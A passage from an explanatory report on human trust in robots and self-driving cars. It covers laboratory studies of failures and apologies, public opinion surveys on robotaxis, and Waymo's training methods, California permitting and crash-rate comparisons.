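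People who based their trust on a count of the robot's successes and failures could produce the same pattern. In the model above, early failures halve average trust over the session but leave final trust unchanged, so a questionnaire at the end would not detect the difference. The 2013 result therefore shows that early failures make people distrust a robot for longer, which is reason enough for some of them to stop using it. It does not show that those who continue end up trusting it less.

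### Automation that gets better or worse

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested automation that improves steadily, as a learning car should. In the first experiment, 98 people each viewed 300 images online and judged whether each contained more blue or orange squares. The colours were split 51 to 49, and each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer first. For 53 participants, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block of 50 images and improved by ten percentage points per block until it was perfect. The other 45 had the same sequence in reverse. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 every ten images.

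Both groups saw the aid make 75 errors, so the counting model predicts that both will finish with a trust of 0.50. It also predicts that trust in the improving aid will first fall to about 0.25 and then recover. Instead, trust in the improving aid kept falling, even as the aid became nearly perfect. Trust in the worsening aid started high and fell after a delay.

The researchers then tested 49 more people with an aid whose reliability started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. They suggest a target of about 70%, but expect the figure to depend on the application.

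The second experiment supports this advice less strongly than it appears to. The aid that started at 70% was right 270 times out of 300, compared with 225 times for the one that started at 50%. Participants may have trusted it more because it made far fewer errors overall, rather than because it started better. The 70% figure also comes from tasks where a wrong recommendation does little harm. A car that got 30% of its left turns wrong would be too dangerous for a public road, even if its passengers trusted it.

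Participants also never learned whether they or the aid had been right. The researchers, at Dalhousie University's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, suggest that people quickly decided the aid wasn't worth considering and stopped checking it. Without feedback, they had little chance of discovering that it had improved. This would be a form of giving up, although participants still had to complete every trial. But their accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they probably kept following at least some of its advice while reporting less and less trust in it.

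Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the experiment with 80 people and gave them the right answer after every image. Trust still stayed roughly level in both groups as the aid's reliability changed, which suggests that missing feedback had not been the main problem. The group whose aid started out reliable trusted it more throughout, even in the last block, when its aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

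Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that early errors do lasting harm to trust. Both groups saw the same number of errors, but the group that saw most of them early trusted the aid less. However, the reported statistics may overstate the strength of this evidence. The test comparing the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, far too many for 80 people, so it may have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

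Giving up can't fully explain this result, since everyone saw 300 correct answers. Participants seem to have formed an opinion of the aid early and then hardly revised it. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 virtual-reality study, supports the first part of this explanation, because its participants judged how reliable a robot was before they had seen enough evidence to know.

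### Experiments in which trust recovered

For *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After the last video, they made a final judgement without betting. The researchers combined choice and confidence into a scale from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

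The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. The robot's score fell by an average of 3.40 points when it failed to grasp the bottle and 2.46 when it froze. The score changed less when the robot handled the wrong object, with average changes between −1.68 and +0.19. Some participants may not have regarded this as a failure, since 42% of those who saw the robot throw away a reusable flask said it had completed the task. The evidence for differences between the types of failure was weak after correction for multiple tests.

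Everyone then watched two successful attempts. Afterwards, 95% of participants backed the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Average confidence was 3.88 among those whose first video had shown only a failure and 4.58 among the rest. Part of this gap may be due to the second group having seen one more success. Trust recovered much faster than the counting model predicts. After one failure and two successes, the model's estimate of trust is 3/7, or 0.43, which would make the coin the better bet.

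Trust in a simulated self-driving car recovered almost as quickly. Bender and colleagues cite Kraus and colleagues for the view that trust takes time to build and falls, at least temporarily, after an unexplained failure. In 2019, Kraus and colleagues published two experiments in a driving simulator at Ulm University, with 31 and 47 participants. The car drove and overtook by itself on a motorway while the participants played a game on a tablet. For some of them, the system malfunctioned partway through, and the car slowed to a stop at the side of the road. In the second experiment, half the participants had learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and experienced one in practice.

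The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. In the groups without a malfunction, the measurements come from the same points in the drive.

| Group | Before | Just after | One measurement later | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, not explained | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
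| Second experiment, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, no explanation | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

Trust fell by about half a point after the unexplained malfunctions and recovered almost fully by the next measurement. At the end of the drive, trust did not differ significantly between participants who had experienced an unexplained malfunction and those who had experienced no malfunction. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. The malfunction also came after several smooth manoeuvres and did no harm, so these experiments provide little evidence about trust in a car that performs badly from the start.

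In the first experiment, the car asked every participant to take control once early in the drive and once at the end. Trust dipped after the first request but recovered by the next measurement. After the second request, it was still falling at the next measurement. One would expect the opposite if early disappointments did more harm, although participants may have been annoyed at having to take over again.

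*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 people at the University of Melbourne each solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures did not lower trust significantly further. The paper cites an earlier study by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure also caused the sharpest drop.

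Participants rated the robot close to the top of the scale after one perfect puzzle, so the first failure may have mainly corrected an overestimate. The results therefore do not show that first failures are uniquely damaging. The researchers collected no ratings after the third and fifth puzzles, when the robot made no errors and trust might have recovered. Trust did not differ significantly between participants who saw the same kind of failure repeated and those who saw different kinds, although after two failures the second group rated the robot as less intelligent.

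The experiments in which trust recovered differ from those in which it didn't in at least two ways. Violette's robot failed once, and the car at Ulm malfunctioned once in the main drive, whereas Rittenberg's improving aid made 25 errors in its first 50 answers. People can also easily see that a bottle has landed in a bin or that a car has overtaken safely, but they can't easily tell whether an image is 51% orange. People may forgive an isolated error once they see the machine succeed, but form a lasting bad opinion after a long run of poor performance. No experiment here varied the number and timing of failures separately, so this is a guess. If it is right, one embarrassing failure in a car's first week would harm trust less than poor driving throughout its first three months.

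### When a faultless start makes people stop watching

People can trust a machine too much if it works well at first. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, participants whose aid started out perfect became much less accurate as the aid got worse, which suggests that they kept following its advice. The other group's accuracy depended less on the aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, in which people decide early that the automation works and become less critical of it. They inferred this from participants' accuracy and did not directly measure how often people followed the advice.

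In the counting model, trust can adjust slowly after a good start. After 100 successes in a row, trust is 0.99. If the machine then starts to fail half the time, trust takes another 100 encounters, including 50 failures, to fall to 0.5. A safety driver would need to become more careful before the first of those failures.

Even systems that are not especially safe often start without an error. A car that makes 99 out of 100 left turns correctly has about a 60% chance of completing its first 50 without a mistake. A safety driver who has watched only those 50 faultless turns has no first-hand evidence that the car makes mistakes, so their caution has to come from training or from knowing how the system has performed with other drivers.

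A passenger in a driverless car has nothing to supervise, so overtrust mainly affects the decision to get in. A pedestrian who trusts the car too much may step into the road expecting it to stop.

### Warnings, apologies and explanations

In the simulated car, trust barely changed after a malfunction among participants who had malfunctions explained to them beforehand, as the table shows. They had not started the drive with significantly less trust than the others. They had also experienced a practice malfunction, however, so either the explanation or the practice could explain the result. Bender and colleagues also cite research in which warnings before a robot's performance dropped prevented a decline in trust.

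People could be warned that the machine is still learning. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) describes a plan to study this with a robot that prepares food and medicine, but reports no results. Some participants would watch videos of the robot learning by trial and error, in some cases with help from a person, and others would see it download the finished skill. All would then see the same final performance, followed by nine test attempts with a success rate of about 80%, which they could interrupt with a stop button. Moorman and colleagues expected people to trust the robot more if they had watched it learn, because they would understand it better. It is also plausible that they would trust it less, because they would have seen it fail while learning.

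A robot can also display its confidence. In the 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues, this feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. This may be more useful for safety than a change in trust, because people could take over at the right moment without changing their general opinion of the robot.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people made correct decisions faster when an automated aid's reasoning was easier to see, taking 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0, but they did not trust the aid more. The aid's reliability affected trust, which averaged 3.14 with the more reliable version and 2.30 with the less reliable one.

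Tabatabaei and colleagues tested three ways for a robot to respond to its own failures. In the first, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In the second, it apologised, admitted that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem. In the third, it apologised, explained the error and, where possible, corrected it. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, both kinds of apology led to significantly higher trust than silence, and the apology with an explanation was not significantly better than the vague one. Neither apology made a significant difference after the robot had frozen, perhaps because it had already resumed work by the time it spoke.

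Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise to do better restored more trust than an explanation, and another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A car that is still learning will probably make the same kind of mistake again, so it should not promise otherwise. They also cite a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. A self-driving car could correct itself after a missed exit, but not after a collision.

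Most of these studies treat higher trust as success, which is misleading when the machine is unreliable. If a car still gets one turn in ten wrong, an apology that restores a safety driver's full trust makes the road more dangerous. Repairing trust helps only when it has fallen below what the machine's performance justifies, as it had for people who still distrusted an aid after it had stopped making mistakes. Warnings and reports of the machine's confidence seem safer than apologies, because they help people know when to be careful.

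### Small stakes and short sessions

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. A wrong bet on Violette's robot cost $2, participants in the colour experiments risked a small bonus at most, and nobody in the simulated car could be hurt. Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, point out that little is known about how people react when a robot damages property or injures someone. A fatal crash can change opinion among people who have never been near the car, and it can close the company that built it. An experiment in which trust recovers after a robot drops a bottle is poor evidence about how the public would respond to a fatal crash or whether the company would survive it.

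The sessions were also short. Yang's experiment took about half an hour, as did the six puzzles in Melbourne, and the first Ulm experiment took 75 minutes. Self-driving cars improve over months or years, during which people may forget an early failure, or tell friends about it and become more set in their opinion. People who gave up might also try again after hearing that the cars had improved. These experiments could not measure any of this. They also kept most participants engaged to the end, whereas a disappointed robotaxi customer can stop booking.

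Participants were also users of the machine or people asked to judge it. They had a task to complete, and most could see the machine succeed as well as fail. Pedestrians and other drivers, by contrast, have little reason to notice a car that passes without incident. Suppose 100 self-driving cars pass a pedestrian safely and two come frighteningly close. If she noticed every car, her trust under the counting model would be 101/108, or 0.94. If she noticed both close passes but only five of the safe ones, it would be 6/13, or 0.46. She also can't opt out as a rider can, because the cars will still be on her street.

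## Surveys of the public and of riders

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer for a robot experiment, and pollsters can repeat a question for years, whereas most laboratory sessions last about an hour. But most people surveyed about driverless cars have never been in one, so they are largely guessing how they would feel.

### Reluctance in 2026

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Most (71%) said they would be not too or not at all comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable.

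Attitudes vary a lot between countries. The polling company YouGov asked people in eight countries about riding in a self-driving car and found that Britons were the most wary (*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*). Auto Express reports that 73% of Britons would be uncomfortable, compared with 63% of Americans, 44% of Singaporeans and 41% of Poles (*Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*). Across 31 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that on average 36% of people expected to feel safe and 36% expected to feel unsafe.

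The answers also depend on the task people imagine the car doing. JD Power (2026) found that 54% of consumers had high trust in automated vehicles for jobs such as picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. The wording of the question matters too. A study by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade, found 55% of Americans open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults under what conditions they would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi, 53% said they would not under any circumstances.

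The latest survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), from early 2025, covers drivers only. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid. F&I Magazine reports that 53% of drivers in the same survey said they would not hail a robotaxi.

The highest figure comes from an online poll of 2,023 adults commissioned in March by a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But 83% were concerned about sharing it with large lorries, which people meet every day, so "concerned" means much less than "unwilling". The group lobbies for minimum federal safety standards, and 61% said such standards would address their concerns. The sponsor's interest doesn't make the result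 wrong, and in May YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), with no such sponsor named, found that 71% of 1,112 US citizens wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less.

Some of this reluctance comes from concern about job losses. Even perfect driving would not remove that concern and might increase it. In the May poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes research in which 85% of 4,631 adults expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. The research appeared in 2026, but Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) dates the survey to late 2021.

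### How many people have ridden

Cox Automotive found in October that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi, more than three times the share in Pew's survey. Other surveys found shares closer to Pew's. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a university research centre's survey in which 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) gives a Gallup figure of 10%.

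| Survey | Date | Sample | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (James) | October 2025 | US adults | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 US citizens | 4% |
| Cox Automotive (Scripps News) | October 2026 | Americans | 18% |

The eight months between Pew's survey and Cox's explain little of the gap. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a rise of 13 percentage points would mean about 35 million new riders. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* puts Waymo's paid rides at nearly half a million a week in spring 2026. At that rate, Waymo would provide about 17 million rides in eight months, many of them to repeat customers. Growth, shared rides and other operators would raise the number of new riders, but probably not to 35 million.

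Cox's figure should have been lower than Pew's, because a robotaxi is only one kind of driverless car. But some respondents may have counted a ride with a safety driver, or one in a private car whose owner was supervising the software. According to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, only 58% of Americans in JD Power's 2026 survey could correctly define full automation. If Pew's 5% is right, Cox's 18% would require about one in seven people who had never ridden in a driverless car to say yes by mistake.

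The choice of respondents could have a similar effect. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. A sample with too many well-educated city dwellers would therefore overstate ridership considerably. Neither Scripps News nor Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* describes Cox's sampling method, so it is unclear how likely this is.

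Pew's figure is easier to believe. Waymo carries passengers in Los Angeles County. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May found that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service. It would be odd if more than three times that share of the whole country had done so by October.

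### Does riding build trust, or do trusting people ride?

Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Batur and Pendyala also counted people who were only somewhat comfortable, and found that nearly 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

Riding may have made riders more comfortable, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to ride. Pew's figures imply that 50 of every 1,000 adults have ridden in a self-driving car, and that 20 of those 50 are very or extremely comfortable, compared with about 47 of the other 950. If riders had started out with the same level of comfort as non-riders, only two or three of the 50 would have been very or extremely comfortable beforehand, and riding would account for about 17 more.

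Now suppose that riding changed nobody's mind. Then 67 of the 1,000 people were comfortable all along, and 20 of them (30%) took a ride, compared with 30 of the other 933 (about 3%). Comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely to ride as the others. A difference that large is believable, since Batur and Pendyala found that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 and over. Pew's whole gap could therefore come from who chose to ride.

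Cox's study offers better evidence that riding has some effect, because Cox asked riders whether their views had changed. Marketplace reports that 83% said their perception of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. However, they were judging their earlier opinion from memory, and "improved" could mean slightly less nervous or fully convinced. If Cox's 18% includes people who had never been in a driverless car, this result includes them too. Both explanations are probably partly true, but these surveys cannot separate them.

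Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would help show whether riding changes their views. Pew may already have some of this data, because its late-2021 and 2026 surveys used the same standing panel. Researchers could compare panel members who answered both surveys and rode in between with similar members who did not ride. Offering free rides to randomly chosen people would be a stronger test, though it could not show how those who declined would have reacted to a ride.

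Residents of cities with self-driving cars have not all chosen to ride in them, so their opinions are a useful check on surveys of riders. The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 of the city's registered voters in 2026. According to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Kothari also reports more acceptance in places where robotaxis already operate. But companies choose where to launch and may prefer cities that will welcome them, so the acceptance may have preceded the cars. In Los Angeles County, most residents remained sceptical of the cars' safety even with them on their streets.

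Even if riding in a self-driving car builds trust, it does so only for people willing to get in, which leaves out anyone put off by an early failure.

### Before and after the Uber and Cruise crashes

AAA has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. It ran surveys before and after both the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi injured one.

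| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| Early 2025 | about 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten percentage points after the Uber crash. *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies* (Bellon, 2020) reports an even larger rise among millennials, from 49% to 64%. That article dates from 2020, but *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* (Hawkins) had reported the 73% figure in May 2018. Almost all of the increase remained a year later, when AAA surveyed 1,008 people (Insurance Journal, 2019). This recovery was much slower than the one in the Ulm driving simulator, which took minutes.

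The size of the crash's effect depends on the starting point. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fears were beginning to wane in late 2017. But three-quarters of drivers had been afraid early that year, according to *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2017), so the rise after the crash returned opinion roughly to where it had been a year before. Fatal Tesla crashes were also in the news at the time, so the Uber crash may not account for the whole rise.

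Cox Automotive's 2018 study casts more doubt on the effect of the crash. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that 54% of people who had not heard of accidents such as the Uber death thought autonomous vehicles would improve safety, compared with 55% of those who had. This comparison has its own weakness, since people who follow news about self-driving cars may have liked them more to begin with.

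It is harder to say when the effect ended. Fear had dropped to 55% by 2022, but more drivers were unsure. Only 4% were unsure in early 2017, while Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 25% for 2024. Some of the apparent recovery may be people moving from "afraid" to "unsure", perhaps because AAA changed the answer options. That shift would not affect the share who would trust the car, which was 19% in early 2017 and 13% in 2025.

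Fear did not rise after the Cruise crash. It had risen by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, before the crash, an increase that surprised AAA's director of automotive research, Automotive Fleet reported. JD Power's index of confidence in automated vehicles also shows no lasting fall. It was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026, though the surveys could have missed a brief dip. Since fear rose by 13 points in a year without a crash as prominent as Uber's, the ten-point rise after Uber's crash is weak evidence that the crash caused the increase.

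### More rides without much more trust

Paid rides have grown quickly. Early in 2026, Herbert wrote in *Driverless cars* that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 a week, about half of Kothari's figure for the spring.

In both 2018 and October 2025, 19% of Americans told Gallup they would own or lease a driverless car. Over the same period, the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%. In YouGov's polls, however, the share of US citizens enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 (*Driverless Cars*, 2025) to 32% in May 2026. That rise is slightly larger than sampling error would explain, but it is too recent to call a trend.

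These results are consistent because a robotaxi company needs few customers to grow. If each regular customer took two rides a week, half a million weekly rides would require 250,000 people, or about 0.1% of US adults. The 7% in Pew's survey who would be very or extremely comfortable represent about 19 million adults. Ridership could double several more times even if no one who is now reluctant changed their mind.

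Paying for a ride is better evidence of trust than telling a pollster one would take it. But the number of rides also depends on how many cars a company has and where it may operate, and it does not measure the views of people who stay away. For now, public reluctance seems more likely to slow the spread of driverless cars through politics than through a lack of customers. In YouGov's May poll, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it. YouGov (2026) polled 5,168 British adults in January, and 62% said fully driverless cars should not be allowed on British roads.

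### People on foot and on bicycles

Most surveys ask about riding in self-driving cars, although pedestrians and cyclists face the risk without the benefit of a ride. When pollsters have asked about walking or cycling near these cars, the answers have been at least as negative. In the May poll, 62% of US citizens said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. In the same poll, 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to encounter at a pedestrian crossing, while 11% thought a driverless car was safer. Batur and Pendyala found that 22% would be comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

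Most of these people were imagining the situation. Only 19% of YouGov's respondents said driverless taxis were available in their city or town. A resident who crosses in front of the cars every day knows much more about them than someone who has never seen one, but a national average counts both equally. JD Power's first robotaxi study included people who had encountered the cars in their neighbourhoods. According to CBT News' *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis*, 27% of non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with them.

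None of these polls counted close passes, sudden stops or blocked crossings, so they cannot link a pedestrian's opinion to what the cars did near her. Batur and Pendyala asked about walking and cycling in a single question, although a cyclist may share a lane with a self-driving car for several minutes and a pedestrian is usually near one for a few seconds. The polls of adults leave out children, and San Francisco's covered only registered voters.

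More trust would not necessarily make pedestrians safer. About one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than one with a human driver. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to say this as people who had not. Riders may be overconfident, because their confidence comes from trips on which the car probably stopped for everyone.

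## The record of robotaxi fleets and the gradual widening of their use

Robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Nearly all of this evidence is about one company, Waymo, which also produced much of the analysis.

### How the cars learn

Waymo does its trial-and-error learning in a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In a separate process, a program called the Critic looks for poor driving in recordings of driverless trips on real streets. Waymo generates better versions of what the car did, trains the driving program on them and tests the result in the simulator. It releases the new version to the fleet only after an internal review finds no unreasonable risk.

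Suppose the cars brake late whenever a bus pulls out from a stop. The Critic might flag several hundred such moments, and the next version of the driving software would train on altered copies of them in which the car slows down earlier. This training requires no trial and error around buses on the street, but passengers and bus drivers have to put up with the late braking until the update arrives.

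The driving program, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving program risks "grading its own homework", and the shared origin makes that risk harder to rule out. If the underlying model doesn't recognise a row of cones as a lane closure, the car may drive through it, the Critic may miss the mistake, and the simulator may never produce the scene. Someone outside the loop then has to notice the problem, and Waymo says it also uses feedback from riders and communities.

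While a Waymo car is driving, a separate program checks every path the driving program proposes and blocks any that would break a physical limit or risk a collision. This checker serves the same purpose as a shield, but Waymo builds it partly from learned components and claims no mathematical guarantee for it.

The value of simulated driving depends heavily on how realistic the simulator is. Waymo (2026) has built one that can start from a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. Waabi, a competitor, claims a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how similarly its software drives in simulation and on the road. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), other companies don't share similar measurements. Even a high score would be weak evidence that a simulator reproduces the rarest events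 accurately, because there is hardly any real driving to compare them with.

A company can also compare its software with a human driver without letting the software control the car. Tesla described this method, which it calls shadow mode, at an investor event in 2019. While a person drives, the software computes what it would have done, and the car records cases where that differs from what the driver did. This puts nobody at extra risk, but these records, like other recordings of driving, cannot show what would have happened if the software had been in control.

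None of these methods requires a car to take random actions among the public, and no robotaxi company has announced that its cars do so. The remaining exploration happens when a company deploys a finished policy in conditions the policy has not encountered.

### From a safety driver to the freeway

According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Waymo has had permission to test in the state with a safety driver since 2014 and received a permit to test without one in October 2018. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023.

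Newer entrants are moving through similar stages, some of them much faster. Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* (2026) reports that Nuro began road tests of its planned robotaxi with safety drivers in December 2025, and that selected employees of its partner Uber were trying the service by April 2026. Zoox first tested in Los Angeles County with converted Toyota SUVs. In November 2026 it began carrying staff, friends and family in Santa Monica in its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. The waiting list for the public opens in 2027 (Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026)).

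Limiting rides to staff keeps the public from being exposed to risk as passengers, but it doesn't protect pedestrians. An employee who rides has agreed to the risk and probably knows the system's weaknesses, while a person crossing the street in Santa Monica is as exposed on the first day of staff rides as on the first day of public ones. The risk to people outside the car depends more on how many vehicles are running, how fast they drive and which streets they use than on who is riding.

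Expanding to a new type of road can go wrong even after years of success in cities, as Waymo's experience on American freeways (motorways) shows. Waymo was testing on California's freeways by August 2024 and carried passengers on them from November 2025, according to UA.News' *Kalifornia zakazała Waymo przejazdów autostradami* (2026). It paused freeway rides in May 2026 over concerns about construction zones and resumed them in late July. On 11 November, the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere but continued testing with specialists at the wheel, returning it to the first stage.

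A self-driving car that can't work out how to get through a construction zone on a city street can often stop and wait for remote assistance. On a highway at 65 mph, a car covers 29 m every second, and stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. Long experience with construction zones in cities may therefore make a company overconfident about handling them on highways.

Robotaxis can also face unfamiliar situations in cities where they already operate. After a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo (2026) told regulators about two cases in which first responders had to move its cars by hand. A power cut can affect many cars at once, unlike most mistakes by human drivers.

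Weather is another gap in the record. Permits for driverless tests in California often cover light rain and fog. Waymo states on its safety page that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, but it now also carries passengers in Denver, where snow is common. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only five warmer places, so it gives little evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Denver winter.

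### Permits in California and from the federal government

California enforces the stages by law. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply for commercial deployment. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles must cover 500,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe.

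A test of 50,000 miles can expose only gross faults. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 4.06 crashes of the kind people would report to the police per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At that rate, an average driver has an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without such a crash. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance, and in the first phase a safety driver would prevent some of its crashes. Most of the evidence that the car is safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

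In autumn 2026, the California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies permitted to test with a safety driver, six to test without one and four to deploy. Tesla appeared only on the list for testing with a driver. The permits limit where, when and how fast the cars may drive. WeRide may test driverless cars in San Jose and Santa Clara only in daytime and at up to 50 mph, while Mercedes-Benz may deploy its system on certain freeways only in daytime and at up to 40 mph.

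Carrying passengers requires approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in addition to the DMV's. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* shows four kinds of permit, covering pilot programs and full deployment, each with or without a driver in the vehicle. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo still needed the CPUC's consent to serve San Diego after the DMV had widened the company's territory. A letter from Huneycutt (2026), a CPUC manager, concerns Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

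An ordinary charter permit does not impose the safety reporting or public data requirements that apply to Waymo, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). A company that carried passengers under such a permit, with a driver at the wheel, could gain experience and revenue while disclosing much less.

The new rules also give officials more options after a company has its permit. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather without closing the whole service. In November, it imposed such a restriction on Waymo, barring its cars from freeways. To return, Waymo must show that its cars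 reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

The federal government, by contrast, regulates the vehicle more than the service. On 30 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted Zoox an exemption to put up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year into commercial use. The exemption does not replace California's permits. In August, Road to Autonomy reported that Zoox had started charging for rides in Las Vegas while its San Francisco rides remained free. California's powers also end at the state line, so Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was its own.

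### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 if humans had been driving. The figures include every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

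The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
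| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

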